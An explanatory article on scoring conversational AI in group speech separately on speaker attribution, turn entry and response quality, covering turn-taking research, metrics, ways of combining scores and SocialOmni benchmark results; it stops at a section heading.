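# Scoring conversational AI on speaker recognition, timing and response quality separately

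## What a system must get right in one turn of conversation

Conversational AI is software that takes part in spoken dialogue with people. Familiar examples, such as voice assistants on phones and smart speakers, have mostly served one person at a time, who gives a command, stops, and waits for the answer. Newer systems also join conversations among several people, in a meeting, a car or a living room. This is harder because people speak to one another as well as to the machine, they pause halfway through sentences, and the assistant should often stay silent. In *Duplex-MPE*, a test of assistants in group conversation, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that most earlier speech tests expect an answer to every item, so a system never earns credit for staying silent.

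To take part in such a conversation, a system needs at least three abilities. It must identify who is speaking and who said what (speaker attribution), decide whether to start speaking at a given moment (turn entry), and give a reply that fits the conversation and its role in it (response quality). Researchers often call these the "who", "when" and "how" axes.

### One moment, three decisions

Suppose Maya, Tom and Priya are choosing a restaurant in a room with an assistant that has a microphone and a camera. Maya mentions that she is allergic to peanuts. As she speaks, the camera is on Tom, who is nodding. Tom suggests "the Thai place, or", stops for a second to think, and adds "the one by the station". Maya then turns to the assistant and asks whether she could eat anything at the Thai place.

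The assistant has to recognize that the speaker asking the question is the one who mentioned the allergy. It has to stay quiet while Tom thinks, then start promptly once Maya has finished. Its reply has to name a dish that Maya can safely eat, and be brief enough that the three of them can continue deciding.

Speaker attribution fails if the system credits Maya's remark to Tom because Tom's face is on screen. *SocialOmni* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on short video clips, found that most of the models tested made this mistake when the camera cut to a listener while the speaker kept talking off-screen.

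Turn entry fails if the assistant starts talking at Tom's "or", or if it doesn't respond to Maya's question. Ma and colleagues found extreme cases of both failures among eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download. PersonaPlex stayed quiet in only 840 of the 20,360 stretches of talk where it should have. Freeze-Omni began a new reply to only 29 of 2,000 requests. On response quality, a third system, FLM-Audio, was talking after 1,901 of those requests but answered only two of them correctly. A language model wrote these conversations and a synthesiser voiced them, so the rates could well differ in real conversations.

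An early mistake can also ruin steps that would otherwise have gone well. Suppose the assistant has wrongly recorded Maya's peanut allergy as Tom's. It waits for Maya to finish, replies on time, and recommends the pad thai, which usually comes with peanuts. A tester who checked only the timing would give it full marks, and one who checked only whether the reply was fluent and on topic might do the same. Xie and colleagues warn that testing the abilities in isolation can therefore overstate a system's competence. The harm depends on the request, though, and the mix-up would have done none if Maya had asked when the Thai place closes.

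A similar three-part breakdown already existed for text chat. In *Multi-User Chat Assistant (MUCA)*, Mao, Ting and colleagues (2024) designed a chatbot for group discussions around "what" to say, "when" to respond and "who" to answer, and *GroupGPT* (2026) credits them with formalising the scheme first. Their "who" refers to the person or people the chatbot should address, not to speaker attribution. Text chat prints a name beside every message, so software doesn't have to work out who wrote it, whereas speech has no such labels. The chatbot did have to decide when to respond, although timing is far tighter in speech. It ranked seven strategies, including "keep silent", and followed the highest-ranked one whose conditions were met. Work on text chat continues with *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), which pairs three people with an AI facilitator that can step in unprompted.

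### How people take turns

The standard account of human turn-taking dates from 1974, when Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, drew a short set of rules from tape recordings of natural talk. Speakers build turns out of units (a word, a phrase, a clause, a sentence) whose ends a listener can see coming. The end of a unit is a "transition-relevance place", a point where somebody else may properly start. At each such place the rules apply in order:

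1. If the current speaker has selected someone to speak next, for instance by asking that person a question, the person selected has both the right and the duty to speak.
2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may go on, and the rules apply again at the next such place.

Knowing when to speak therefore depends partly on knowing who is talking to whom. In one of the transcripts, Sy asks Jim whether he saw *Death of a Salesman* the night before, and Jim says no. Sy asks whether he never saw it, and Jim says no again. Then Sy asks "Ever seen it?" and Jay answers. Nobody uses a name, but the change from "never" to "ever" helps to show that Sy is now asking someone else. A listener who had lost track of the earlier exchange would miss this.

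The handover is also very fast. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, studied ten languages and found that speakers of all of them avoid overlap and keep silences short. According to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the average gap before an answer to a yes/no question was 208 milliseconds, ranging from about 7 for Japanese speakers to about 469 for Danish speakers. The gap is usually rounded to 200 milliseconds, but this may be a little high, since *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages that found an average of 59 milliseconds.

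People cannot produce speech that quickly without preparation. In *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, Levinson and Torreira (2015) compare the gap between turns with laboratory measurements of speaking. Naming a picture takes about 600 milliseconds: 175 to settle on the concept, 75 to find the word, and 350 to assemble its sounds and prepare to articulate them. Describing a simple scene in a sentence takes about 1,500 milliseconds. A listener who waited for silence before planning a reply would respond far too late. Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners predict where a turn is heading, prepare an answer while it is still going on, and hold that answer back until the speaker's words and intonation signal the end. In a quiz experiment they describe, brain recordings showed that contestants started planning within half a second of hearing enough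 to know the answer, even when the question was unfinished.

Reacting to silence can explain only a minority of transitions between speakers, even though over 40% of transitions have gaps longer than 200 milliseconds. Levinson and Torreira argue that people need about 200 milliseconds to recognise a silence, since consonants such as "t" contain short silences, and another 350 to choose between even two ready-made responses. A speaker who waited for silence would therefore take about 550 milliseconds to respond, but between 70 and 82% of transitions in the recordings at issue took less than 500.

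Another reason silence is a poor sign that a speaker has finished is that pauses within a turn tend to be longer than gaps between turns. In *TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled 30 hours of two-person conversation. The median gap was 0.38 seconds when one speaker followed another without overlap, while the median pause within one person's speech was 0.51 seconds. Tom's hesitation is therefore likely to last longer than the silence after Maya's question, and an assistant that starts after a fixed length of silence will tend to interrupt people who are still thinking. The 1974 rules predict this difference, because a speaker who stops at a possible ending gives everyone else the first chance to start.

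Listeners make sounds while someone else is speaking. A backchannel is a short signal, such as "mm-hmm", that shows attention without claiming the turn. An interruption takes the turn before the speaker has finished. Jiang and colleagues counted 7,917 backchannels on which their annotators agreed, and 1,151 interruptions that took the floor. An assistant that stopped at every sound from a listener would usually stop unnecessarily, but if it ignored them all, it would talk over people who wanted it to stop. A failed attempt to interrupt also sounds the same at first as a successful one.

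Timing also carries meaning. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to precede unwelcome answers, and that listeners infer an unwelcome answer from gaps of 600 milliseconds. An assistant's slow "yes" may sound reluctant even if the words that follow are well chosen.

### What each design can lose

Most voice assistants in use are cascades, as *DuplexCascade* (2026) notes. A speech recogniser turns sound into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it out. A voice activity detector, which separates speech from silence, typically determines when the user's turn ends. Engineers like this arrangement because they can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. But only text reaches the language model, so emotion, speaking rate and prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) are lost, as *TASTE2* (2026) explains. Speaker identity is also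 lost unless the designers add a component that labels the voices. Without one, Maya's allergy would reach the model as a line of text with no speaker attached. Delays also add up across the stages, and *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) finds that they often push the reply far beyond the sub-second timing of human conversation.

An omni-modal model takes in text, sound and images or video together, so in principle tone of voice and lip movements can inform the reply directly. But according to Xie and colleagues, most video encoders work at too coarse a time scale to match a voice closely to a face. Models may also fail to use the information they do capture. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared models that take speech directly with cascades built on the same language models. One of them, Ultravox, was almost indistinguishable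 from its matching cascade, and the models retained vocal cues internally without using them. Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its cascade, and the cascades did better in background noise. Whether a system is called omni-modal or a cascade is therefore weak evidence of which cues it picks up.

"Full-duplex" means able to listen and speak at the same time. The term concerns timing, so a cascade can be full-duplex too. *DuplexCascade* does this by passing the language model small chunks of speech instead of whole turns. A system that isn't full-duplex cannot process an interruption while it is replying. Full-duplex models can lose information of another kind. Moshi, a widely copied open model, has one audio stream for its own voice and one for the user's, which suits a phone call. *MultiTalk* (2026) trains a Moshi-type model for group conversation but keeps the two streams, mixing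 everyone else's voice into the user's. The model may still tell people apart by voice, but it no longer has separate channels to show who is speaking.

### Turning behaviour into numbers

Turn entry is the simplest example of how the common scores work. A test might use 100 moments from recorded conversations, with 20 at which an assistant should speak and 80 at which it should stay silent. A careful assistant might speak 15 times, 12 of them correctly. A silent one would never speak. A talkative one might speak 60 times, including all 20 times it should.

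| Assistant | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 89% | 80% | 60% | 0.81 |
| Silent | 80% | undefined | 0% | 0.44 |
| Talkative | 60% | 33% | 100% | 0.58 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. Precision is the share of an assistant's entries that were right, which is 12 out of 15 for the careful assistant. Recall, also called coverage when applied to turn entry, is the share of proper openings that the assistant took, here 12 out of 20. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. For the careful assistant's decisions to speak, F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60), or 0.69. The same calculation for its decisions to stay silent gives 0.93, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The assistant that never speaks scores higher than the talkative one on accuracy, because silence is usually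 the right answer, but lower on macro-F1.

Response quality has no such answer key, since many replies may fit. Testers can ask people for ratings or use a model judge, a language model that reads the conversation and grades the reply. Xie and colleagues average the scores of three judges, each of which gives a reply 25, 50, 75 or 100. Ma and colleagues have one judge compare each answer with a prepared one, and human reviewers agreed with 99 of 100 sampled verdicts. That agreement is good evidence that the judge is reliable on questions with a definite answer, but weaker evidence that it can grade qualities such as tact. The judges in both tests work from transcripts, so they would miss a sarcastic tone.

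Judges can also grade only the replies a system gave. The average of those grades is the system's conditional quality. If the careful assistant's 12 well-timed replies average 90 and the talkative one's 20 average 75, the careful one looks better. But its average drops to 54 if its eight missed openings count as zeros.

Ma and colleagues give each system four scores: how often it starts a fresh reply to a request, how often its answers are correct, how often it keeps quiet when it should, and how often it stops talking once a person has settled the question. They keep the scores separate, arguing that success on one cannot make up for failure on another. Their results for requests that name the assistant support this. A plain average would give Voila 0.64 and Realtime-Venus-Audio 0.51, although Voila answered correctly about 1% of the time and Realtime-Venus-Audio 23%. Voila would rank higher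 largely because it keeps quiet and stops promptly. But a buyer has to pick one assistant, and four separate scores don't provide an overall ranking. Can any single total rank such systems without hiding a failure like Voila's, or should the scores stay separate?

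## When separate scores tell more than one total

Every total has weights, even if its designer never chose any, because a plain average counts each score equally. When systems have different strengths, the weights can decide which one comes out ahead. Take three invented assistants, with scores from 0 to 1 on each ability:

| Assistant | Speaker attribution | Turn entry | Response quality | Equal weights | Turn entry counted double |
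|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Birch | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Cedar | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Ash and Birch reply equally well, so their ranking depends only on the weights given to speaker attribution, where Ash leads by 0.25, and turn entry, where Birch leads by 0.20. Ash has the higher total when the weight on attribution is more than four-fifths of the weight on turn entry, and Birch does when it is less. A company that wants accurate records of who agreed to what in meetings could reasonably pick Ash, while a carmaker worried about an assistant talking over the driver could just as reasonably pick Birch.

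Cedar scores below Ash on all three abilities, so no set of positive weights can put Cedar ahead. One system dominates another, as Ash does Cedar, when it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A buyer can drop a dominated system without choosing weights, provided the gaps are larger than chance would produce. But dominance rarely leaves just one candidate, because a system that is better on even one score isn't dominated, and each added score is another chance for that to happen. In the test by Ma and colleagues, for example, neither Voila nor Realtime-Venus-Audio dominates the other.

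Differences in spread can also give one score more weight than another. If attribution scores run from 0.20 to 0.90 across the systems in a test, while response quality runs only from 0.60 to 0.70, an equally weighted average ranks the systems in nearly the same order as attribution alone. Testers can correct this by rescaling each score to the same spread, but each system's total then depends on which other systems are in the test.

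### How stable are combined rankings?

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat a benchmark as an election in which tasks are voters and models are candidates. Some benchmarks average each model's scores across tasks. Others use only the order of the models on each task, and rank a model by how often it beats other models.

For benchmarks that use only the order, Zhang and Hardt proved a version of Arrow's theorem, a result about voting from 1950. Suppose there are at least three tasks and three models, and the benchmark must produce an overall ranking from any possible combination of task rankings. Then it cannot meet all of these conditions:

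- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- No single task settles every comparison by itself.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, and not on which other models are present.

Rankings by win rate violate the last condition. In one of Zhang and Hardt's examples, two models tie for first place after nine tasks. A new model then joins and loses to one leader on all nine tasks but to the other on only six. This breaks the tie, although the original models keep the same order on every task.

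The theorem doesn't apply to averages of raw scores, because adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. Zhang and Hardt tested seven such benchmarks for another weakness. They simulated replacing part of a task's answer key with random labels, which keeps the models in the same order on that task but brings their scores closer together. This affects the average in the same way as reducing the task's weight. They then searched for the combination of reductions that would change the overall ranking most. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six tasks, at least one of the top 100 models could move about 85 places. The more the models' relative performance varied across a benchmark's tasks, the more its ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96 on their main measure.

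These are worst cases, in which a task could lose almost all its weight. Even if every task kept at least half its weight, a model on OpenLLM could still move about 45 places. Zhang and Hardt call the changes "irrelevant", which is debatable, because a buyer who cares more about one task has a good reason to weight it more. Their result is better read as a warning that the choice of weights matters a great deal only when tasks disagree. The tasks in conversation tests may well disagree, since Xie and colleagues found a different leader for each ability.

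Majority voting among the scores doesn't reliably produce a ranking either. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models on logic questions by accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so majority voting gave no consistent order. The paper searched through combinations of three measures and found a cycle like this in 51 of 57 school and university subjects.

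They also found conditions that rule such circles out. One is that the models can be arranged in a single line so that the rankings on each measure peak at one point and fall with distance from it. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined. A consistent overall ranking is therefore sometimes possible, but a tester has to check for it.

### Getting everything right in the same case

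A test that reports three separate scores and no total does not show how often the system gets all three things right in the same case. The scores only set limits on this rate, called joint success.

Call the three success rates *a*, *b* and *c*. Joint success cannot exceed the lowest of them, because every fully successful case is also a success at the weakest stage. The lower limit comes from counting failures. The stages fail in shares 1 − *a*, 1 − *b* and 1 − *c* of the cases. If no two failures ever fall in the same case, they spoil 3 − *a* − *b* − *c* of the cases between them, and if some coincide they spoil fewer. At least 1 − (3 − *a* − *b* − *c*) of the cases must survive, which simplifies to *a* + *b* + *c* − 2. If that number is negative, the limit is zero. So:

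max(0, *a* + *b* + *c* − 2) ≤ joint success ≤ min(*a*, *b*, *c*)

A system that scores 0.70 on speaker attribution, 0.60 on turn entry and 0.50 on response quality fails 30, 40 and 50 times at those stages in 100 cases. Joint success, the share of cases that pass all three stages, depends on how these failures overlap. The 120 failures could be spread so that every case has at least one, in which case joint success is zero. If they overlap as much as possible, they all fall within the same 50 cases and joint success is 0.50. If the stages succeed or fail independently, joint success is 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 0.21.

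Higher scores narrow the range of possible joint success. A system that scores 0.90 on each of the three abilities can fail in at most 30 of 100 cases, so its joint success lies between 0.70 and 0.90, and would be 0.73 if the abilities were independent. The same scores could still describe a system that fails in anywhere from one to three conversations in ten.

A system can score lower on every ability and still be the better one to talk to. A system that scores 0.45 on all three abilities is behind the 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 system on each. Yet its joint success, the share of cases where it gets all three right, could be 0.45 while the other's is zero.

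Assuming that the three scores are independent is a poor default. Background noise can spoil speaker recognition, timing and the reply together, so an assistant gets all three right more often than the product of the scores would predict. Improving one score can also lower another. An assistant that waits longer hears more of the conversation, so its best replies may come too late.

Multiplying the scores gives an exact joint score only when each later score covers just the cases that passed the earlier stages. Xie and colleagues meet this condition when they multiply coverage by conditional quality. Both numbers come from the same 128 moments at which the assistant should speak, and the result equals the average quality across those moments, with each missed one counted as zero. But they test speaker attribution on a separate set of items, so you can't tell from their results how often a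 model gets the speaker, the timing and the response all right.

A profile therefore needs a joint measurement beside it, on the same cases. The most useful record is a count of each combination of failures. The invented counts below again give scores of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50:

| What failed | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 |
| Turn entry only | 15 |
| Response quality only | 5 |
| Speaker attribution and response quality | 20 |
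| Turn entry and response quality | 15 |
| All three | 10 |

If fixing one stage leaves the others unchanged, turn entry is the bottleneck, the stage whose improvement would raise joint success most. Perfect turn entry would raise joint success from 35% to 50%. Response quality has the lowest score, but perfect replies would raise joint success only to 40%, because a poor reply was the only problem in just five cases.

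That condition may not hold. In the 20 cases where attribution and the reply both failed, the reply may have failed because of the attribution, as when an assistant recommends pad thai to Maya after attributing her peanut allergy to Tom. Better attribution would then fix those cases too and raise joint success to 55%. Failure counts alone don't show whether the attribution errors caused the bad replies or merely coincided with them.

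### Is a subscore worth reporting?

Separate scores are more detailed than a total but noisier, because each is based on fewer questions. Educational testers face the same trade-off when they decide whether to give students a mark for each part of an exam. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a rule based on prediction error for making this decision.

Haberman's rule is to report a subscore only if it predicts the student's true subscore better than the total mark does. A true score is the average a student would get over many equivalent exams, and an observed mark is a noisy measurement of it. A tester can estimate a student's true mathematics subscore from either the observed mathematics mark or the total mark. The total has less noise, so if students who are good at mathematics also tend to be good at everything else, it may predict the true mathematics subscore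 better than the mathematics mark does.

The measure of prediction is the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. A value of 0 means that an estimate is no better than assuming that every student is average, and 1 means that it is perfect. The two values to compare are:

- PRMSE of the subscore = the subscore's reliability
- PRMSE of the total = *r*² × the total's reliability

Reliability is the correlation between marks on two equivalent versions of the test, and *r* is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. Suppose a turn-entry subscore has a reliability of 0.60, the total has a reliability of 0.85, and *r* is 0.90. The total's PRMSE is 0.90² × 0.85, or 0.69. This is higher than the subscore's 0.60, so the total is the better guide to turn entry and the subscore fails. If *r* were 0.70, the total's PRMSE would drop to 0.42 and the same subscore would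 pass.

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, apply the rule to an exam for future primary-school teachers, which has four parts of 30 questions each:

| Part | PRMSE of the subscore | PRMSE of the total | Worth reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | No |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | No |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | No |

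They also show how unreliable subscores based on few questions can be. They built shorter versions of the same exam, each with ten mathematics and ten science questions. On one version, 373 candidates did well in science and poorly in mathematics, which would normally lead a teacher to recommend extra mathematics. On the next version, only 49% of them scored higher in science than in mathematics.

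A long section doesn't always justify a separate score. Another exam in the module has a 55-question vocabulary section with a reliability of 0.85, yet the exam's total predicts the true vocabulary score slightly better, at 0.87. The section makes up so much of the exam that its true score and the true total are almost the same thing.

Most subscores in real exams add nothing to the total score. Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, applied the rule to tests in actual use. The 2011 module reports that 16 of the 25 tests surveyed had no subscore that added anything to the total, and in the other nine only some did. Simulations suggested that a subscore needs about 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85, after correction for noise. In a separate check of 94 subtests, described in *Calculating the number of marks needed in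 a subtest to make reporting*, only 16 passed.

Sinharay and colleagues recommend considering a middle course, a weighted average of the subscore and the total. This raised the PRMSE of the science part from 0.72 to 0.83, but it makes a candidate's science mark depend partly on how well the candidate reads.

Noise is easier to reduce when testing AI than when testing people, because a model can answer thousands of questions without fatigue. A turn-entry score of 60% from 200 decisions has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which falls to about 2 with 2,000 decisions. The correlations are harder to estimate, because a conversation test may include only a dozen models, some of them closely related, whereas the teachers' exam had several thousand candidates. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that even in education, Haberman's method doesn't account for sampling variability.

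The rule is also limited because it compares prediction errors averaged over all the systems tested. A total could therefore qualify as the better predictor overall and still be badly wrong about one unusual system. A buyer most needs the separate scores for such a system, for example an assistant that does everything well except recognise voices.

### Abilities that rise together

The strongest argument for a single total is that AI models good at one thing tend to be good at others. Brennan (2011) notes in *Utility Indexes for Decisions about Subscores* that if every question measured the same trait, no subset could measure anything else, and subscores would have no justification.

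Benchmarks for language models come fairly close to this. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 configurations of recent models with scores on all twelve benchmarks of a public leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores. The standard checks supported just one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share.

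Other data also show that models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in scores on ten benchmarks across 156 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not far below the 0.79 for those in the same category.

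Zhu also tested whether the three factors predict scores better than a plain average, by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, the average explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, but it also appeared on seven of the eight remaining benchmarks. It held only for linear prediction methods, which fitted these data best, and reversed for methods based on decision trees. Zhu concludes that one index captures most of the differences between models, but that the remaining differences justify publishing the benchmarks separately.

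The general factor may partly reflect that newer and larger models are better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied an earlier leaderboard and concluded that its dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size. A total that separates this year's models from those of two years ago could therefore be much less useful to a buyer choosing among this year's.

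It is also unclear whether the pattern extends to spoken conversation. Zhu's main analysis left out the leaderboard's only benchmark with images, and none of the twelve benchmarks measured the timing of a spoken reply. Abilities outside text may behave differently. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, much smaller component, on which models that do well at acting as agents do badly at vision and mathematics, though its statistical significance is borderline.

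A system's timing can depend as much on its voice activity detector as on its language model, so there is little reason to expect systems that reason well to also have good timing. Testing this would require scoring many conversational systems on speaker recognition, timing and response quality.

### Weights learned from users

If a total has to have weights, one way to choose them is to find out what users care about. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a method for doing so with telephone-style assistants, such as one that looks up train times. People carry out set tasks with the assistant and then rate their satisfaction. The tester measures how well each task succeeded and what it cost the user, for instance in extra turns or corrections. A linear regression then finds the weights with which those measures best predict the ratings:

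performance = α × N(κ) − (*w*₁ × N(*c*₁) + *w*₂ × N(*c*₂) + …)

Here κ is task success, *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the costs, and α and the *w*s are the weights. N puts each measure on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Task success is how closely the information the user and the assistant exchanged matches the information the task required, corrected for chance. If the two sets of information match on a share P(A) of the items and would match on a share P(E) by chance, then κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)).

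Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data from 16 users of two train-timetable assistants. Agent A asks the user to confirm each detail and gets more of the information right, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66 for Agent B. But its conversations average 27 utterances spent repairing misunderstandings, against about 10 for Agent B. The regression gives task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, and together they account for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. Agent B gets the higher overall score, 0.44 against −0.44, even though it succeeds less often. With so few users, the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

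The method can estimate how much satisfaction changes with each measure for a particular set of users and tasks. Once the weights are known, a designer can also predict satisfaction without running another survey. In principle, it would be straightforward to extend the method to group conversation by adding attribution errors, interruptions and late replies as penalties.

But the weights depend on the data used to fit them. If every assistant in a study recognised speakers perfectly, attribution would get no weight, however much users would mind mistakes. Weights are also harder to interpret when measures are correlated. In the train example, the number of utterances drops out of the formula partly because it correlates at 0.91 with the number of repairs. Its absence therefore doesn't mean that users enjoy long conversations.

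Walker and colleagues themselves warn against applying a formula to other assistants or tasks without testing it. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that in later experiments with assistants for email, voice dialling and train times, PARADISE could predict ratings but could not distinguish between groups of users. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) adds that researchers now use PARADISE mainly as a baseline because modern chatbots are too complex for it.

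Satisfaction also doesn't fully measure quality. Maya might give top marks to an assistant that quickly and politely recommends the pad thai, because she wouldn't yet know it contains peanuts. And because the formula adds its terms, enough speed could offset any number of dangerous answers.

### Four ways to combine scores

Whether strength in one ability should make up for weakness in another depends on the rule for combining them as well as on the weights. Three more invented assistants show how much the rule can matter:

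| Assistant | Speaker attribution | Turn entry | Response quality | Mean | Minimum | Product | Possible joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.34 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| Lopsided | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | **0.77** | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Mixed | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 | **0.40** | 0.25 to 0.55 |

Each of the three ranks first under one rule. Lopsided has the highest mean because its excellent timing and attribution offset its poor replies. Averaging suits abilities that can substitute for each other, such as two kinds of general knowledge, but it suits conversation less well, since perfect timing doesn't help a listener who gets the wrong answer.

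Steady has the highest minimum. When systems are ranked by their minimum, a high score can't make up for a low one, so a serious weakness is hard to hide. But the ranking ignores everything above the lowest score, so Lopsided could lose half its attribution accuracy without its minimum changing. Ranking this way also assumes that the scales are comparable, and it isn't obvious that 0.55 for timing is worse than 0.60 for quality. Noise also distorts the ranking, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be one that chance has lowered.

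Mixed has the highest product of scores. The product penalises a low score more than the mean does but still gives credit for improvement on any axis. Doubling all the scores on one axis would not change the ranking by product, so the choice of units matters less. However, people may easily mistake the product for how often all stages succeed together. For these separate overall scores, the two are equal only if failures at different stages are unrelated.

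An all-must-pass rule is applied to each case instead of to overall scores. A case passes only if the assistant identifies the speaker, starts speaking at the right moment and gives an adequate reply, so the result measures how often it does all three together. The rule needs no weights and doesn't assume that the three are independent. EVA-Bench, a test of voice assistants in whole conversations, uses a rule of this type.

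A total that counts a reply as a success only if it passes on speaker recognition, timing and response quality needs a pass mark for quality, and moving that mark can change the ranking. It also gives a slightly late reply the same score as a dangerous one. On hard tests most systems may score near zero, which hides differences between them and any progress they make. A low total doesn't show which stage is responsible, so developers would still need the separate scores.

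A buyer can combine these approaches without settling on exact weights, by first using the separate scores to rule out any assistant that falls below a minimum on some ability, then ranking the rest by joint success. A minimum of 0.50 on each ability rules out Lopsided. The choice between Steady and Mixed then depends on how often each gets a whole turn right, and their separate scores don't show which one does so more often.

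## Tests on fixed video clips: one benchmark, two sets of results

SocialOmni scores the same models on speaker attribution, turn entry and response quality, so it is a good example of what a profile reveals in practice and how easily it can change. Xie and colleagues published the benchmark in March 2026 and had replaced the paper with a rewritten one by September. Both versions score the same eleven omni-modal models, but the top models for turn entry and response quality differ between them.

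### What the models have to do

The clips last 10 to 30 seconds and come from talk shows, interviews, family conversations, films and similar material. Three annotators checked each item, and senior reviewers settled their disagreements.

For 2,000 of the items, the model has to identify the speaker in a marked stretch of the clip. It chooses among four options, which combine two speakers with two lines of speech. A clip of Maya mentioning her allergy could have these options:

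| | Right words | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Right speaker | Maya: "I'm allergic to peanuts" | Maya: "I went there last week" |
| Wrong speaker | Tom: "I'm allergic to peanuts" | Tom: "I went there last week" |

This design can separate two kinds of mistake. A model that chooses Tom with the right words has followed the speech but credited the wrong person, while one that chooses Maya with the wrong words has identified the speaker but misunderstood the speech. The main score treats both as wrong, because it counts only the fully correct option. A model that understood every word but couldn't tell the speakers apart would have to guess between two options and would score about 50%, as would one that always knew who was speaking but understood nothing. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing option A would score 28%, because A was correct for 569 of the 2,000 questions in the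 first version.

Another 200 or so items cover turn entry and response quality. Each clip stops at a chosen moment, and the model decides whether a particular person in the video should start speaking. In the revised version, the right answer is yes for 128 of these items and no for the other 72. If the model correctly says yes, it writes that person's next line. Three model judges compare the model's line with one written by a human, and each scores the model's line 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100.

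The model therefore takes the place of a participant in the conversation, such as a guest on a talk show. An assistant listening to the same conversation might be right to stay silent at many of the moments when the guest should speak, so good scores on turn entry are only indirect evidence that a model would behave well as an assistant.

### Combining coverage and quality

For replies, the revised version reports coverage, conditional quality and their product, the joint score. GPT-4o spoke at 39 of the 128 openings, so its coverage was 30.47%. Its replies averaged 76.50, the highest conditional quality of any model, and its joint score was 76.50 × 30.47%, or 23.31. VITA-1.5, an open-weight model, averaged only 49.93 for its replies but spoke at 113 openings. Its joint score was 49.93 × 88.28%, or 44.08, the highest of the eleven models.

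Which of the two is better depends on how much a missed chance to speak matters. Scoring it as zero seems right when someone has asked a direct question, but it is harsh when the conversation would continue well without the missing remark.

The joint score also has no penalty for speaking out of turn. VITA-1.5 made 131 correct decisions out of 200, of which 113 were decisions to speak and 18 were decisions to stay silent. It should have stayed silent at 72 moments, and GPT-4o did so at 62 of them. A model that always chose to speak would have full coverage, and its interruptions would not lower its joint score. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and account for such errors in the precision of the turn-entry decisions, which they report separately.

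### What the first version found

In the first version, Qwen3-Omni led on speaker attribution (69.25%), Gemini 3 Pro on turn entry (67.31%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash on response quality (85.08 out of 100). Xie and colleagues concluded that a single total score would hide important gaps.

Qwen3-Omni's lead on speaker attribution is fairly secure. Its 95% interval is 67.2 to 71.2%, just above the interval for Gemini 3 Pro, which came second with 64.99%. Gemini 3 Pro's lead on turn entry is much less certain because it comes from only 209 items. Its interval of 61 to 74% overlaps with the interval for Qwen3-Omni, which scored 63.64% with an interval of 57 to 70%.

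A total score would also have been useful here, even though a different model led on each ability. Gemini 3 Pro came first on turn entry and second on the other two abilities, and its equally weighted mean of 71.4 was the highest by almost seven points. It beat eight of the other ten models on every ability. A buyer who wanted a good all-round model could have chosen it without worrying much about how to weight the abilities.

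The mean was less helpful for choosing between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, which tied at about 64.5. They were also almost level on turn entry, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 6 points higher on response quality and 6 points lower on speaker attribution.

### Are perception and generation unrelated?

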